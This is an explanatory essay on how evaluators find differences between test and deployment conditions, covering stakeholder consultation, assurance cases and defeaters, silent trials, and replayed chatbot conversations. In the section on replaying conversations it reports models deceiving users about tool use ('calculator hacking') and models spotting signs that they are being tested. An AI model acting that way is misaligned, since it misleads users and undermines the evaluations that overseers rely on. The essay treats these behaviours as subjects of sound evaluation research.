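| 2 | Participants' characteristics; the welfare system and quality of usual services |
| 3 | The period; the health and welfare system; participants' characteristics; other programmes; how studies define and measure outcomes |

All three groups discussed existing services, but only one put stigma on its final list, even though their members had similar jobs as government advisers and review authors. The researchers did not recruit anyone for being a lone parent on welfare. For the fourth group, which had a different question, the researchers couldn't find enough decision-makers, so review authors played that role.

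Munthe-Kaas and colleagues also watched a real review team use the guide. The team's leader invited people with personal or professional experience of the subject, picked eight factors in advance and turned them into plain questions. The reviewers then mostly listened. Few of the problems from the simulated meetings appeared. However, this was only one meeting, and its participants were also better prepared.

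Researchers running trials of AI tools also have to choose their participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against relying on convenience samples, which consist of the people who are easiest to recruit. Results from people who already know AI tools well may not hold for those with less experience.

Evaluators must then decide which groups to score separately, and the most obvious grouping can hide the difference that matters. Munthe-Kaas and colleagues give a fictionalised example about women who have a companion during labour. Reviewers compare high-income with middle-income countries and find no substantial difference in the benefits. But the programme works less well than expected in some places where women can't choose their companion, the ward has little space or companions have different tasks. If the reviewers had first asked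 people from those places, they could have grouped the studies by these three conditions instead of by income.

Evaluators of a medical chatbot may do better to group patients by how they describe their symptoms than by where they live. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 failed consultations between language models and simulated patients. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. Every type of failure was more common with patients of low literacy, and models failed to ask those questions much more often when patients described their symptoms vaguely, differences that an average over all patients would not show.

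Some groups need a separate test because the service reaches them differently. ReachMD's *Advancements in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening* (2025) reports an evaluation of Google's retinal system in a mobile service for First Nations patients in the Pilbara, a remote region of Australia. The system caught every case that needed a referral, with a specificity near 95%. Its good results in Thailand could not have established that it would perform this well in the Pilbara service.

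### What consultation cannot settle

People who volunteer for interviews are rarely typical. They may be more confident with technology or angrier about it, and those with the least time seldom take part. This makes interviews a poor way to estimate how often something goes wrong, but they can still identify differences to test, since one person's report is enough to put a difference on the list. If a nurse reports working in a dark room, for example, evaluators can test dim images and measure how much the lighting matters. When nobody in a narrow group mentions a problem, that is only weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

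Testers may also be unable to measure a difference that people point out. In a review of online couples therapy, stakeholders worried that the results would depend on people's digital skills, which none of the studies had recorded. The reviewers found from national statistics that Norway resembled the countries in the studies, and concluded that the worry was minor. National statistics are a reasonable substitute, but a national average is weak evidence about the couples who sign up.

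Some concerns are hard to score. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters judged the models' communication skills in twelve of the longest conversations from Bean and colleagues' trial. When a model failed to respond, one rater took it for a technical fault and the other called it "hostile". An evaluator could count missing replies, but the count wouldn't capture what bothered the second rater. It is better to report such a concern as untested than to omit it because nobody has a score for it.

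Consultation can also be a formality, where an organisation holds the meetings and then runs the tests it had already planned. The Thai researchers avoided this by changing their protocol during the study. TRANSFER offers some protection because reviewers write the chosen factors into their plan before they see any results. In its last stage, stakeholders can comment on the discussion but cannot alter the findings. This limit is appropriate because a law firm's managers, for example, shouldn't be able to overrule a measured defect rate. An evaluator could go further and publish, for each concern, the test it led to or the reason there was none.

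Even so, nobody has shown that consultation makes evaluations more accurate. One participant in the TRANSFER tests asked whether better dialogue with stakeholders is "in fact useful in the end", and Munthe-Kaas and colleagues leave it to future research to compare reviews that use the approach with reviews that don't. The Thai study is good evidence that asking can reveal an important difference, but it is only one case.

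Asking users also fails when they would not notice the fault. If a legal memo omits the controlling case, a reviewing lawyer who has never heard of that case will say the memo was fine. To find that kind of error, someone has to assume the memo is wrong and work out how that could have happened.

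## Finding differences by arguing against the safety claim

Some evaluators look for differences between test and deployment by writing out the argument that the system will work in use, then having someone try to refute it. To see why this can help, suppose the Ontario firm gives the same memo to two lawyers, asking one to confirm that it is sound and telling the other that it contains a serious mistake. The second lawyer is more likely to run her own search, and so to notice that the controlling case is missing.

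*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers who argue for the safety of their own system are often reasoning towards an answer they already want. They may unintentionally test its hacking ability on tasks that don't bring that ability out. The remedy is to give other people the opposite goal of arguing against the safety claim. In court, the prosecution and the defence are biased in opposite directions, so their biases partly cancel out.

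Outside reviewers of a missile defence system once found that it could launch a missile by accident. Someone involved attributed this partly to the reviewers' mindset, because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) cites the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft as an example of the confirmation bias that can arise when engineers focus on proving a claim.

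These are anecdotes, though, and neither compares people who had to attack an argument with similar people who had to support it. The missile reviewers also had the advantage of being new to the system. Attackers plausibly find more doubts, but these examples can't show how many more.

### What there is to attack

The written argument takes the form of an assurance case, as UL 4600 requires for automated vehicles. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, compare an assurance case to a case in court, where lawyers present evidence and also argue about what it proves. The target claim goes at the top. Narrower claims support it, and evidence supports those. With invented figures, a simple case for the legal assistant might look like this:

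| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3% of final memos will contain a substantive defect | The three claims below |
| The model draws sound conclusions from the cases it receives | It answered 450 of 500 benchmark questions correctly |
| The search finds the controlling case | It found the case for 58 of 60 old requests |
| Reviewing lawyers catch most of the remaining defects | They caught 45 of 50 defects planted in old drafts |

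A challenger can attack any claim, any piece of evidence, or any inference from evidence to a claim. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence doesn't establish the conclusion, which may still be true. Henry Prakken drew attention to undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the evidence itself. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate all three kinds with the argument that Harry must be a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

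| Defeater | What it attacks | Harry | The legal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | He renounced his citizenship | In a trial, 6% of final memos had a substantive defect |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | His parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda | The benchmark supplied the controlling case, but the product has to find it |
| Undermining | The evidence | He was actually born in London | The scorer marked wrong answers as right |

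Because Harry's parents are foreign, his birthplace doesn't settle whether he is British. He might still have gained citizenship later by living in the United Kingdom.

Most differences between test and deployment raise the same kind of doubt as Harry's parents. The benchmark score may be accurate and the claim about final memos may be true, but the score doesn't establish the claim. A reviewer who checks only the quality of the evidence can easily miss this, because the evidence itself has nothing wrong with it.

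### Completing the sentence "unless…"

Goodenough and colleagues developed a method, now known as eliminative argumentation, for finding these doubts systematically. It goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that we establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. They write each step of an argument as

if *E* then (usually) *C*, unless *R*, *S*, *T*, …

where *E* is the evidence, *C* is the claim, and *R*, *S* and *T* are defeaters. The dots matter, because nobody ever knows the full list of exceptions.

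An evaluator goes through the safety case and looks for doubts by completing the sentence "unless…" for every claim, piece of evidence and inference. She then has three options for each doubt. She can remove it by showing that it is false or by changing the system so that it no longer applies. She can accept it as a residual doubt if the risk is tolerable. Or she can break it into more specific doubts and deal with those separately.

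Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a small drone. The claim is that it can fly safely in the current wind, and the doubt is that there may be unexpected turbulence or wind shear (a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction) higher up. Suppose the evidence is a reading from an instrument at the launch site and a series of successful test flights at the same wind speed. The evaluator might write:

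- The wind is light, unless a building is sheltering the instrument. She removes this doubt by taking a reading in the open.
- The drone has flown safely in this wind before, so it will do so today, unless it was carrying less weight then. Test flights with a full load could remove this doubt.
- The drone can fly safely now, unless the air is rougher higher up. She develops this into a doubt about steady wind, which a forecast for the planned height can remove, and a doubt about brief gusts, which no forecast will fully show. She accepts the doubt about gusts if the route avoids people and the drone can land quickly.

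The same method works when developers test a model without the tools it will have in use. Suppose a developer claims that a model is safe because it can't help an attacker break into well-defended software, which Barrett and colleagues call an inability argument. The evidence is a low score on hacking tasks in which the model could only write text, but customers will be able to give it a web browser and a place to run code.

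The evaluator writes, "The low score shows that the model can't help an attacker, unless tools make up for what it lacks." She can test this doubt by repeating the tasks with tools. If the score rises sharply, the claim may be wrong. If it stays low, a narrower doubt remains that she can't remove with any test today, because somebody may later connect better tools. She can restrict both the claim and the product to the tools she tested, or accept the doubt and set a date for testing again.

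BlackBerry QNX had been preparing conventional assurance cases for its operating system since 2010 and switched to the eliminative approach for its 2018 certification. Its engineers thought this made the case "more honest". They were judging their own company's work, but they could compare the new case with earlier ones for the same product.

### Three doubts out of four

Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as the "absence of doubt". Eliminative argumentation has a measure to match. If evaluators have listed *n* doubts about a claim *H* and removed *i* of them, their confidence is

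*B(H)* = *i*/*n*.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called this a Baconian probability. Goodenough and colleagues apply it to a program with four blocks of code, considering only errors that would make a block fail every time it ran. One successful test runs three of the blocks, which removes three of the four doubts, so the confidence is 3/4.

This does not mean that the program has a 75% chance of being free of such errors, because the measure doesn't include how likely the untested block is to contain one. 2/4 also differs from 1/2, because it leaves two doubts open instead of one.

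On this measure, a test raises confidence only if it removes a doubt, so more benchmark questions with supplied texts would not raise confidence in the assistant's search. Before paying for a test, an evaluator can ask which doubt it could remove.

The number itself is much less useful, because it depends on how people write the list:

| What happens | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The firm lists four doubts and removes three | 3/4 |
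| An employment lawyer then thinks of four more | 3/8 |
| The developer instead splits one of the removed doubts into five | 7/8 |
| The developer instead adds ten trivial doubts and removes them all | 13/14 |

The legal assistant is the same in every row, but its score changes. The lawyer halved the score while improving everyone's understanding of the assistant, and the developer raised it without learning anything. The measure also gives a doubt that would defeat the safety claim the same weight as a minor one. It can show a team's progress through a list of doubts, but it shouldn't be used to compare two systems whose evaluators wrote different lists.

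### Assurance 2.0

An eliminative argument starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby prefer to start with a positive argument that the system is safe (*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, 2024). Their framework, Assurance 2.0, records challenges to that argument as defeaters.

In their example, an electrician has installed a light and wants to show that it works. He argues that the bulb, switch and wiring are in order, and adds a side-claim that nothing else needs checking. A challenger attacks the side-claim by arguing that the light works now but may soon fail. This is a difference in period, because the electrician checked the light on one day and the owner wants to use it for years.

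Evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED removes part of the doubt, but nobody has examined whether the switch and wiring will last. The electrician therefore has to rewrite his claim to include how long the light should work, and find evidence for that.

Assurance 2.0 rates each claim as true, false or unsupported. An open doubt usually makes the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. Suppose the law firm has removed nine of ten doubts, and the remaining one is that the search misses controlling cases. The Baconian score is 9/10, but in Assurance 2.0 the claim about final memos stays unsupported until developers address that doubt. They can refute it, change the system or the argument, or accept it after explaining why its likelihood and impact are tolerable. This rule is better than the Baconian score for deciding whether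 to deploy, because removing nine minor doubts doesn't make up for leaving a serious one open.

The two approaches are otherwise more similar than they look. Bloomfield and colleagues show how to write an eliminative argument within Assurance 2.0, by attaching a defeater that exactly negates the claim. Both approaches also depend on the list of doubts being complete. Refuting every listed reason why the light might be faulty doesn't show that it works if there are other reasons. The electrician's positive argument includes the assumption of completeness as a side-claim, while an eliminative argument can include it as one more doubt, "unless we have missed something". For finding differences, having somebody whose job is to attack the argument probably matters more than whether the argument is positive or eliminative.

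Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible confidence", which means confidence that the claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change that judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) approach it from four directions: the logic of the argument, probability, deliberate challenge and the remaining risks. It falls short of certainty because the judgement may rest on a search for hazards that nobody can declare perfect. People disagree about whether an evaluator can ever be confident that she has overlooked nothing.

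In eliminative argumentation, removing a doubt increases confidence, but one could argue that it only restores the confidence people had before someone raised the doubt. Barrett and colleagues leave the question open. The answer probably depends on the doubt. A firm that knew all along that the search might miss cases should become more confident when a test shows that it rarely does. But nobody should become more confident in a drone because an engineer thought of a far-fetched way for it to crash and then ruled it out.

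### Challenging a case for frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They worked with a case that a model poses no unacceptable risk of helping cyberattackers. They recommend four steps:

1. The developer assembles a team with varied expertise, including cybersecurity, safety engineering and frontier AI.
2. The team attacks its own argument. It can use a checklist, search for doubts with a language model, or hold a pre-mortem, in which members imagine that the case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was.
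3. The developer appoints internal challengers who know the subject but did not help to build the case.
4. Third parties, such as evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers, search for further doubts.

The team revises the case after each round of criticism. Their checklist includes questions about faulty logic, future attackers, connections with other systems, and bias. They also check whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout. For example, "uplift", the extra help an attacker gets from a model, might have a stricter meaning in the top claim than in the tests meant to support it.

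Part of the illustrative case is a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The evidence that it could take the model offline is a successful test of the emergency procedure. The defeater is that the company might not follow the procedure under pressure. The test costs the company little, but a real shutdown could cost it a lot of revenue, so this is a relevant difference between the test and a real emergency. Engineers who looked only at the technical system could easily miss it.

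Doubts that remain unresolved after every round become residual doubts. Barrett and colleagues suggest that AI needs an additional category of residual doubt, called contextual doubt, for outside conditions that affect safety but that the developer can't control. They relate it to the operational design domain of an automated car. Many differences between test and deployment would fall into this category.

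They also tried to calculate their overall confidence in the argument about the seven days, which has seven components that must all hold. If the components are independent and each has probability *p*, the whole argument has probability *p*<sup>7</sup>. To reach 95% overall, each component needs about 99.3%. With less demanding illustrative figures, such as 60% for detecting attacks within a day, the result was about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about every component, gave zero.

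Adding any uncertain component lowers these figures, so a thorough argument can score worse than a careless one. Barrett and colleagues report that the designers of Assurance 2.0 would use the numbers only for comparisons, such as deciding where more evidence would help most. They also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantifying confidence negatively and one positively.

### Doubts written by language models

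Thinking of doubts takes time and imagination, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed the idea in 2023 without testing it. Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Two researchers rated its answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model answered questions about the method well, but the study didn't test whether it could find doubts about a real system.

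Gohar and Lutz tested this with the older GPT-3.5. They gave it claims from two assurance cases for which human analysts had already written defeaters. One case covered the equipment that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, with 103 defeaters, and the other covered a drone's battery, with 20. Two researchers judged how well the model's defeaters matched the human ones. In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%.

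The model also produced five plausible new doubts about the battery. One was that the drone might use extra power repeatedly dodging something, such as birds, which do attack drones. However, the model had trouble producing doubts about unstated assumptions. For instance, one claim about the collider referred to the loss of a particular signal, and the model produced no doubt about whether that was the right signal to monitor. This is a serious weakness for finding relevant differences, since many of them are assumptions that nobody wrote down. The model also produced some far-fetched doubts, such as budget constraints, and the match rates don't reflect how many of these an analyst would have to read.

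*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) summarises a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 wrote 171 doubts about the collider and a car's adaptive cruise control. Three reviewers checked whether each doubt stated what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. About 52% were concrete on all three points, and about 5% were beyond repair. Eight practitioners then used the method on assurance cases and added about 32% of the generated doubts. Only people found some of the doubts (about 23%), and only the model found others (about 30%).

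Viger argues that using language models to generate doubts about a safety claim is relatively safe, because an invented doubt makes engineers too cautious, while an invented answer could make them overconfident. He is right about any single doubt, but a long list of them could also make a team overconfident, because the team may assume that somebody has searched thoroughly.

More recent work suggests that people don't agree on which doubts are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) measured the agreement between two expert reviewers' ratings of the GPT-4 doubts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the two systems and the three points (what, where and why), kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. When rating why the cruise-control doubts mattered, the reviewers agreed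 on 42 of 75, or 56%, when about 57% would be expected by chance.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the rating. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, but this appears to count a rating as correct if it matched either reviewer. When two reviewers disagree and almost never use the lowest of three ratings, nearly any answer will match one of them. The program scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately. Even a perfect version would only predict whether experts find a doubt specific and reasonable, not whether the doubt is true of the system.

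Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate whether doubts were true. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, play experts in different fields and discuss each doubt over several rounds. The panel estimated a 62% chance that developers would have too little visibility of later enhancements to a model, such as new tools. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model can easily share a mistake. The researchers had validated the panel on 100 questions about public events, which is weak evidence that it can judge doubts about a safety case.

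Today's models would probably write more and better doubts than these did, but experts would then have a longer list to judge, and stronger models won't make the experts agree. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the automated approaches as promising but limited in coverage and reliant on human judgement. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) goes further, using language models to review whole assurance cases. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's objection that a generic search for defeaters may not replace an ordinary safety analysis, which still requires someone who knows how a drone's battery fails.

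### Trivial doubts and defeater hacking

Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." Nobody can test a doubt like that. In June 2026, they proposed Defeater Cards, a form that makes people be more specific. They reviewed 46 papers, mostly on assurance cases, and drew from them 16 criteria for documenting a doubt, such as recording who raised it, which conditions it applies to and what risk remains. The card groups these under six questions. A card for the legal assistant's search might contain:

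| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The benchmark supplied the controlling case, but the product has to find it |
| Why? | If the search misses cases, a high score doesn't support the claim about final memos |
| Who? | An employment lawyer and a search engineer |
| When? | After the supplier rebuilds its index or an appeal court changes the rule |
| Where? | The search step, for requests about termination clauses |
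| How? | Test the search on requests with known controlling cases, and repeat after each rebuild |

The questions "when" and "where" are especially useful for comparing a test with deployment, because to answer them the evaluator has to name the conditions under which the doubt applies. She can then check whether the test included those conditions.

Gohar and colleagues present two case studies. In the first, a drone combines data from several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that this made detection more reliable, but it amplified errors when individual sensors were badly calibrated. The drone took evasive action late on two of eight test flights. The second is a molecular program in which DNA strands carry out simple logic. Its designers derived its reaction tolerances from idealised conditions, but the timing drifted in the laboratory.

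These examples show that the form can hold useful information about very different systems. But the researchers chose the examples themselves and left user studies to future work. Until someone runs one, there is no evidence that teams with cards find more relevant differences or write fewer trivial doubts than teams without them.

Some bad lists are deliberate. Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for leaving out, misclassifying or selectively including doubts to make a case look stronger than it is. A developer could raise its *i*/*n* score by filling its list with minor problems it has already fixed and omitting that it tested the model without tools.

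They suggest three remedies. Formal completeness criteria could require a developer to address certain topics, though the developer could still address them superficially. Third-party assessors have less reason to protect the product, but they need enough access to find what the developer left out. A developer that chooses and pays its own assessors may also choose lenient ones. The third remedy, generating doubts automatically from logs and failure histories, is harder to manipulate because the doubts come from what happened in use rather than what the developer chose to write down, provided that the developer doesn't control which logs count.

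## Sampling the deployment setting instead of listing differences

Evaluators can take test cases from usage logs as well as from their own doubts. If the Ontario firm tests its legal assistant on requests its lawyers made last year, those requests will already contain the missing contract terms, odd wording and outdated clauses that someone would otherwise have to think of. Some evaluators conclude that they should spend less time guessing which differences matter and more time measuring in the real setting.

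A case from a Toronto hospital shows why this idea is attractive. Some infants have a swollen kidney because urine doesn't drain properly, and a minority of them need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images which of these infants need surgery. On images held back from the original data, its area under the curve was 0.90. The researchers then ran it for five months on new patients without showing the clinical team its predictions. The area under the curve fell to 0.50, no better than chance, because the model was predicting surgery for every kidney.

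The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, the affected kidney was more often the right one, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Giving the model each patient's age and which kidney was affected raised the figure only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the figure rose to about 0.85.

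An engineer might have put file format on a list of differences, but a urologist or a patient almost certainly wouldn't have. Running the model on new patients exposed the failure anyway, but not its cause, which the team had to find by trying one explanation after another.

### Extending a benchmark result or replacing it

Suppose the firm tests one assistant on its own requests and finds few defective memos. Reynolds argues that this result doesn't confirm the benchmark score. The assistant has the same score on every request, so the score can't explain why some memos were defective and others weren't. The firm has learned that this assistant works on these requests, but not whether a high score predicts good memos.

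Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local evidence takes the place of the benchmark in the firm's decision. To extend the benchmark result instead, the firm would have to test several systems on the same requests and see whether those with higher benchmark scores produced fewer defects. He calls that composition, because the conclusion of one study becomes a premise of the next. He also describes convergence, in which separate studies support the same claim without depending on each other's results.

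If the firm tests the assistant on a sample of its own requests instead of relying on the benchmark, it can approve the assistant without settling whether the underlying model can reason about law. The benchmark may still help the firm decide which products to try. But the test result applies only to this firm's requests, configuration and review procedure, so a second office has to collect its own evidence or justify using the first office's.

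### Logged cases and background trials

The simplest design is to draw past cases from a log by a written rule. Without a rule, whoever picks the cases may favour tidy ones. In Reynolds's hypothetical study of 400 requests, a request is eligible if it is in English, concerns Ontario law, gives the relevant dates and employment facts, and asks one of the two permitted questions. The firm takes only one request from each client file, because requests from the same file resemble each other, and it uses later files than those it used to develop its prompts. Two lawyers list the controlling cases for each request before they see any memo, because otherwise they might unconsciously accept whatever the search found.

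To find out whether a system will work with live data, evaluators run it in the background on new cases, since old cases can't show this. They withhold its output from the people doing the work. Hospitals call this a silent trial, and software engineers call it shadow mode. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at a children's hospital, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. The researchers stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and later compared them with the actual lengths of stay.

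A silent trial also tests practical matters that a spreadsheet of old cases cannot show, such as whether the inputs arrive reliably, whether the predictions come in time and whether there are too many alerts to handle (*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*). But because nobody acts on the output, a silent trial cannot directly show any effect on clinical decisions or workload, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out.

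Youssef, Pencina and colleagues go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023). External validation usually means testing a model on data from one or a few other hospitals, which researchers often choose because the data are available. Youssef and his co-authors doubt that passing such a test is good evidence that the model will work at the next hospital, especially if its inputs reflect how staff deliver care. They say that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

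They propose that each hospital test the model on its own historical data, then run it silently, adjust it if necessary, and revalidate it periodically after deployment. This would have caught the problem with Epic's sepsis model at Michigan before staff relied on it, if the hospital had measured the right outcome.

Hospitals don't yet do this consistently. A review led by Adelaide University researchers found large variations in how silent trials are run and no formal guidelines for them, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials reported measures that weren't clinically useful. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

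### Replaying real conversations

Chatbot developers can build a test from conversations with an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that message and had another model write the next reply. A grading model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check the predicted rates. Most of the comparisons were retrospective, but for GPT-5.4 they fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates.

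They compared this method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, and the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying real conversations also gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

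The method was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Although the test was made entirely of real conversations, they traced most of their largest errors to differences between the software that generated the test replies and the production software. Had the two matched, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

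Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with the logs to 2.44 with WildChat. That is good enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to check whether a rate is below a particular limit.

### Phones in two mines

Evaluators who have only one dataset often split it at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured how misleading this can be. They worked in two German mines, where satellite navigation doesn't work. Ore distorts the earth's magnetic field slightly differently from place to place, so readings from a phone's magnetic sensor can help a model estimate where the phone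 is. In the older mine, the model had to choose among 95 classes, most of which combined a short section of tunnel with a walking direction.

The researchers trained 112 configurations of the model and tested each in increasingly demanding ways. Precision here is the share of the model's guesses for a class that were right, averaged over all classes.

| Test in the older mine | What was new to the model | Median precision |
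|---|---|---|
| Random split | Nothing | 0.99 |
| New phone | The phone | 0.80 |
| New person | The person and the phone | 0.53 |
| 34 months later | The person, a newer phone and the date | 0.34 |

When the researchers compared each configuration with itself, the random split overstated precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person. The main reason is that the model's inputs are overlapping windows of the signal. If a window contains 700 readings and the next starts one reading later, the two share 99.86% of their data. A random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, so the model is tested on near copies of its training data.

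Engineers who relied on the random split would also have chosen worse inputs for the model. In the second mine, adding the phone's tilt to the inputs raised median precision by 0.01 under the random split but lowered it by 0.20 with a new phone and by 0.17 with a new person.

The last row of the table needs care because the later campaign, nearly three years after the first, consisted of just two walks by one person, and only 42 of the 95 classes were still accessible. For the best type of input, precision seemed to fall by 47 points between the campaigns. About half of this fall came from counting the inaccessible classes as failures. Some of the rest may reflect errors in the labels, because the physical markers were gone and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions from old plans. Only two people took part in each mine, so the figure of 0.41 isn't a general estimate of the effect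 of changing the person.

Platte and colleagues held out phones, people and dates. This list of differences was short and sensible, but they still had to draw it up.

### Letting software compare the data

Once evaluators have samples from both the test and the deployment, software can detect that the data differ, estimate how much each difference contributes to a loss of performance, and describe differences in words.

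For a single variable, such as the length of a request, evaluators can use an ordinary statistical test to check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. For text or images, they can use a classifier that predicts which dataset an item came from. If it beats chance on new items, the datasets differ. Williams and colleagues used a version of this method to check simulated coding sessions, in which one model generated the responses that another model's tools would have given. They gave a third model a real session and a simulated one and had it pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, among other aids. A rate of 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell the sessions apart.

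A difference can be detectable without being relevant. In the kidney study, the shifts in age and side were statistically significant, yet correcting for them barely helped. With enough data, almost any two samples will differ detectably in something. *ShapShift* (2026) therefore separates methods that explain how data have changed from methods that explain how the change affects a particular model.

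Many of the second kind use Shapley values, a way of dividing a total among several contributors. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies them to a model that outlines lesions in brain scans. A new hospital may have both a different scanner and radiologists who annotate differently. In an invented example, accuracy is 90% at the old hospital, 80% if only the scanner changes, 85% if only the annotation changes and 70% if both do. Changing the scanner first lowers accuracy by 10 points, and changing it second lowers accuracy by 15 (from 85% to 70%), so the scanner's share of the loss is the average, 12.5 points. Annotation's share, calculated the same way, is 7.5 points, and the two shares add up to the full loss of 20.

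An average drop in performance can hide a severe drop in a small subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore first searches for subgroups where the model's performance has fallen sharply, then looks for the variables whose shifts explain the decline.

These methods need assumptions about how the data arose. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) points out that without such assumptions, infinitely many transformations could have turned the old data into the new. Leest and colleagues found that a wrong assumption can be worse than assuming no change at all. The software also can't attribute a change to a variable that nobody recorded. In Toronto, it could have identified the file format only if someone had kept that information with the images.

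Language models can help when the relevant variable hasn't been recorded. An evaluator gives a model samples of benchmark questions and real requests and asks for descriptions that fit one set better than the other, such as "pastes in a clause without the rest of the contract". She then has a model check each description against fresh samples from both sets and compares the shares that fit, because a model can easily produce a plausible description that isn't true of the data. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use, its written reasoning referred mostly to obvious signs such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. An evaluator would still have to find out whether either feature changes the outcome she cares about.

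### Someone still chooses what to sample

Sampling still requires judgement, because someone has to write the inclusion rule and choose the outcome and the period. The firm's rule excludes requests that lack facts needed for research. If lawyers send such requests anyway, the sample provides no information about them. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attachments, temporary chats and business accounts, so their rates apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

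Supporters of sampling can answer that three written choices are easier to inspect than an open-ended list of differences. The firm can also read a few dozen of the requests its rule rejected and check whether they look like work the assistant will end up doing. This answer is good for the cases and the conditions, because a sample includes differences that nobody has noticed, but it is weak for the outcome. If the firm's scorers check only for invented citations, they won't discover that the search omits controlling cases, even with a thousand real requests.

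### Rare harms and later versions

If a harm occurs with probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million would miss it about 90% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Similarly, for cars, Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

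One remedy is to sample more heavily from the conversations most likely to go wrong and correct for this when estimating the overall failure rate. Suppose 1% of conversations are about medication. An evaluator could draw half her sample from that group and give each of those results less weight in the estimate. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future work. The approach reduces the number of cases needed only if she can tell in advance which conversations are riskier, so she still needs domain knowledge or past failures.

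Evaluators also can't sample a version that doesn't exist yet. Replaying old conversations with a new model partly solves this, but old conversations contain no requests that depend on a tool that hasn't been released. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what models can do.

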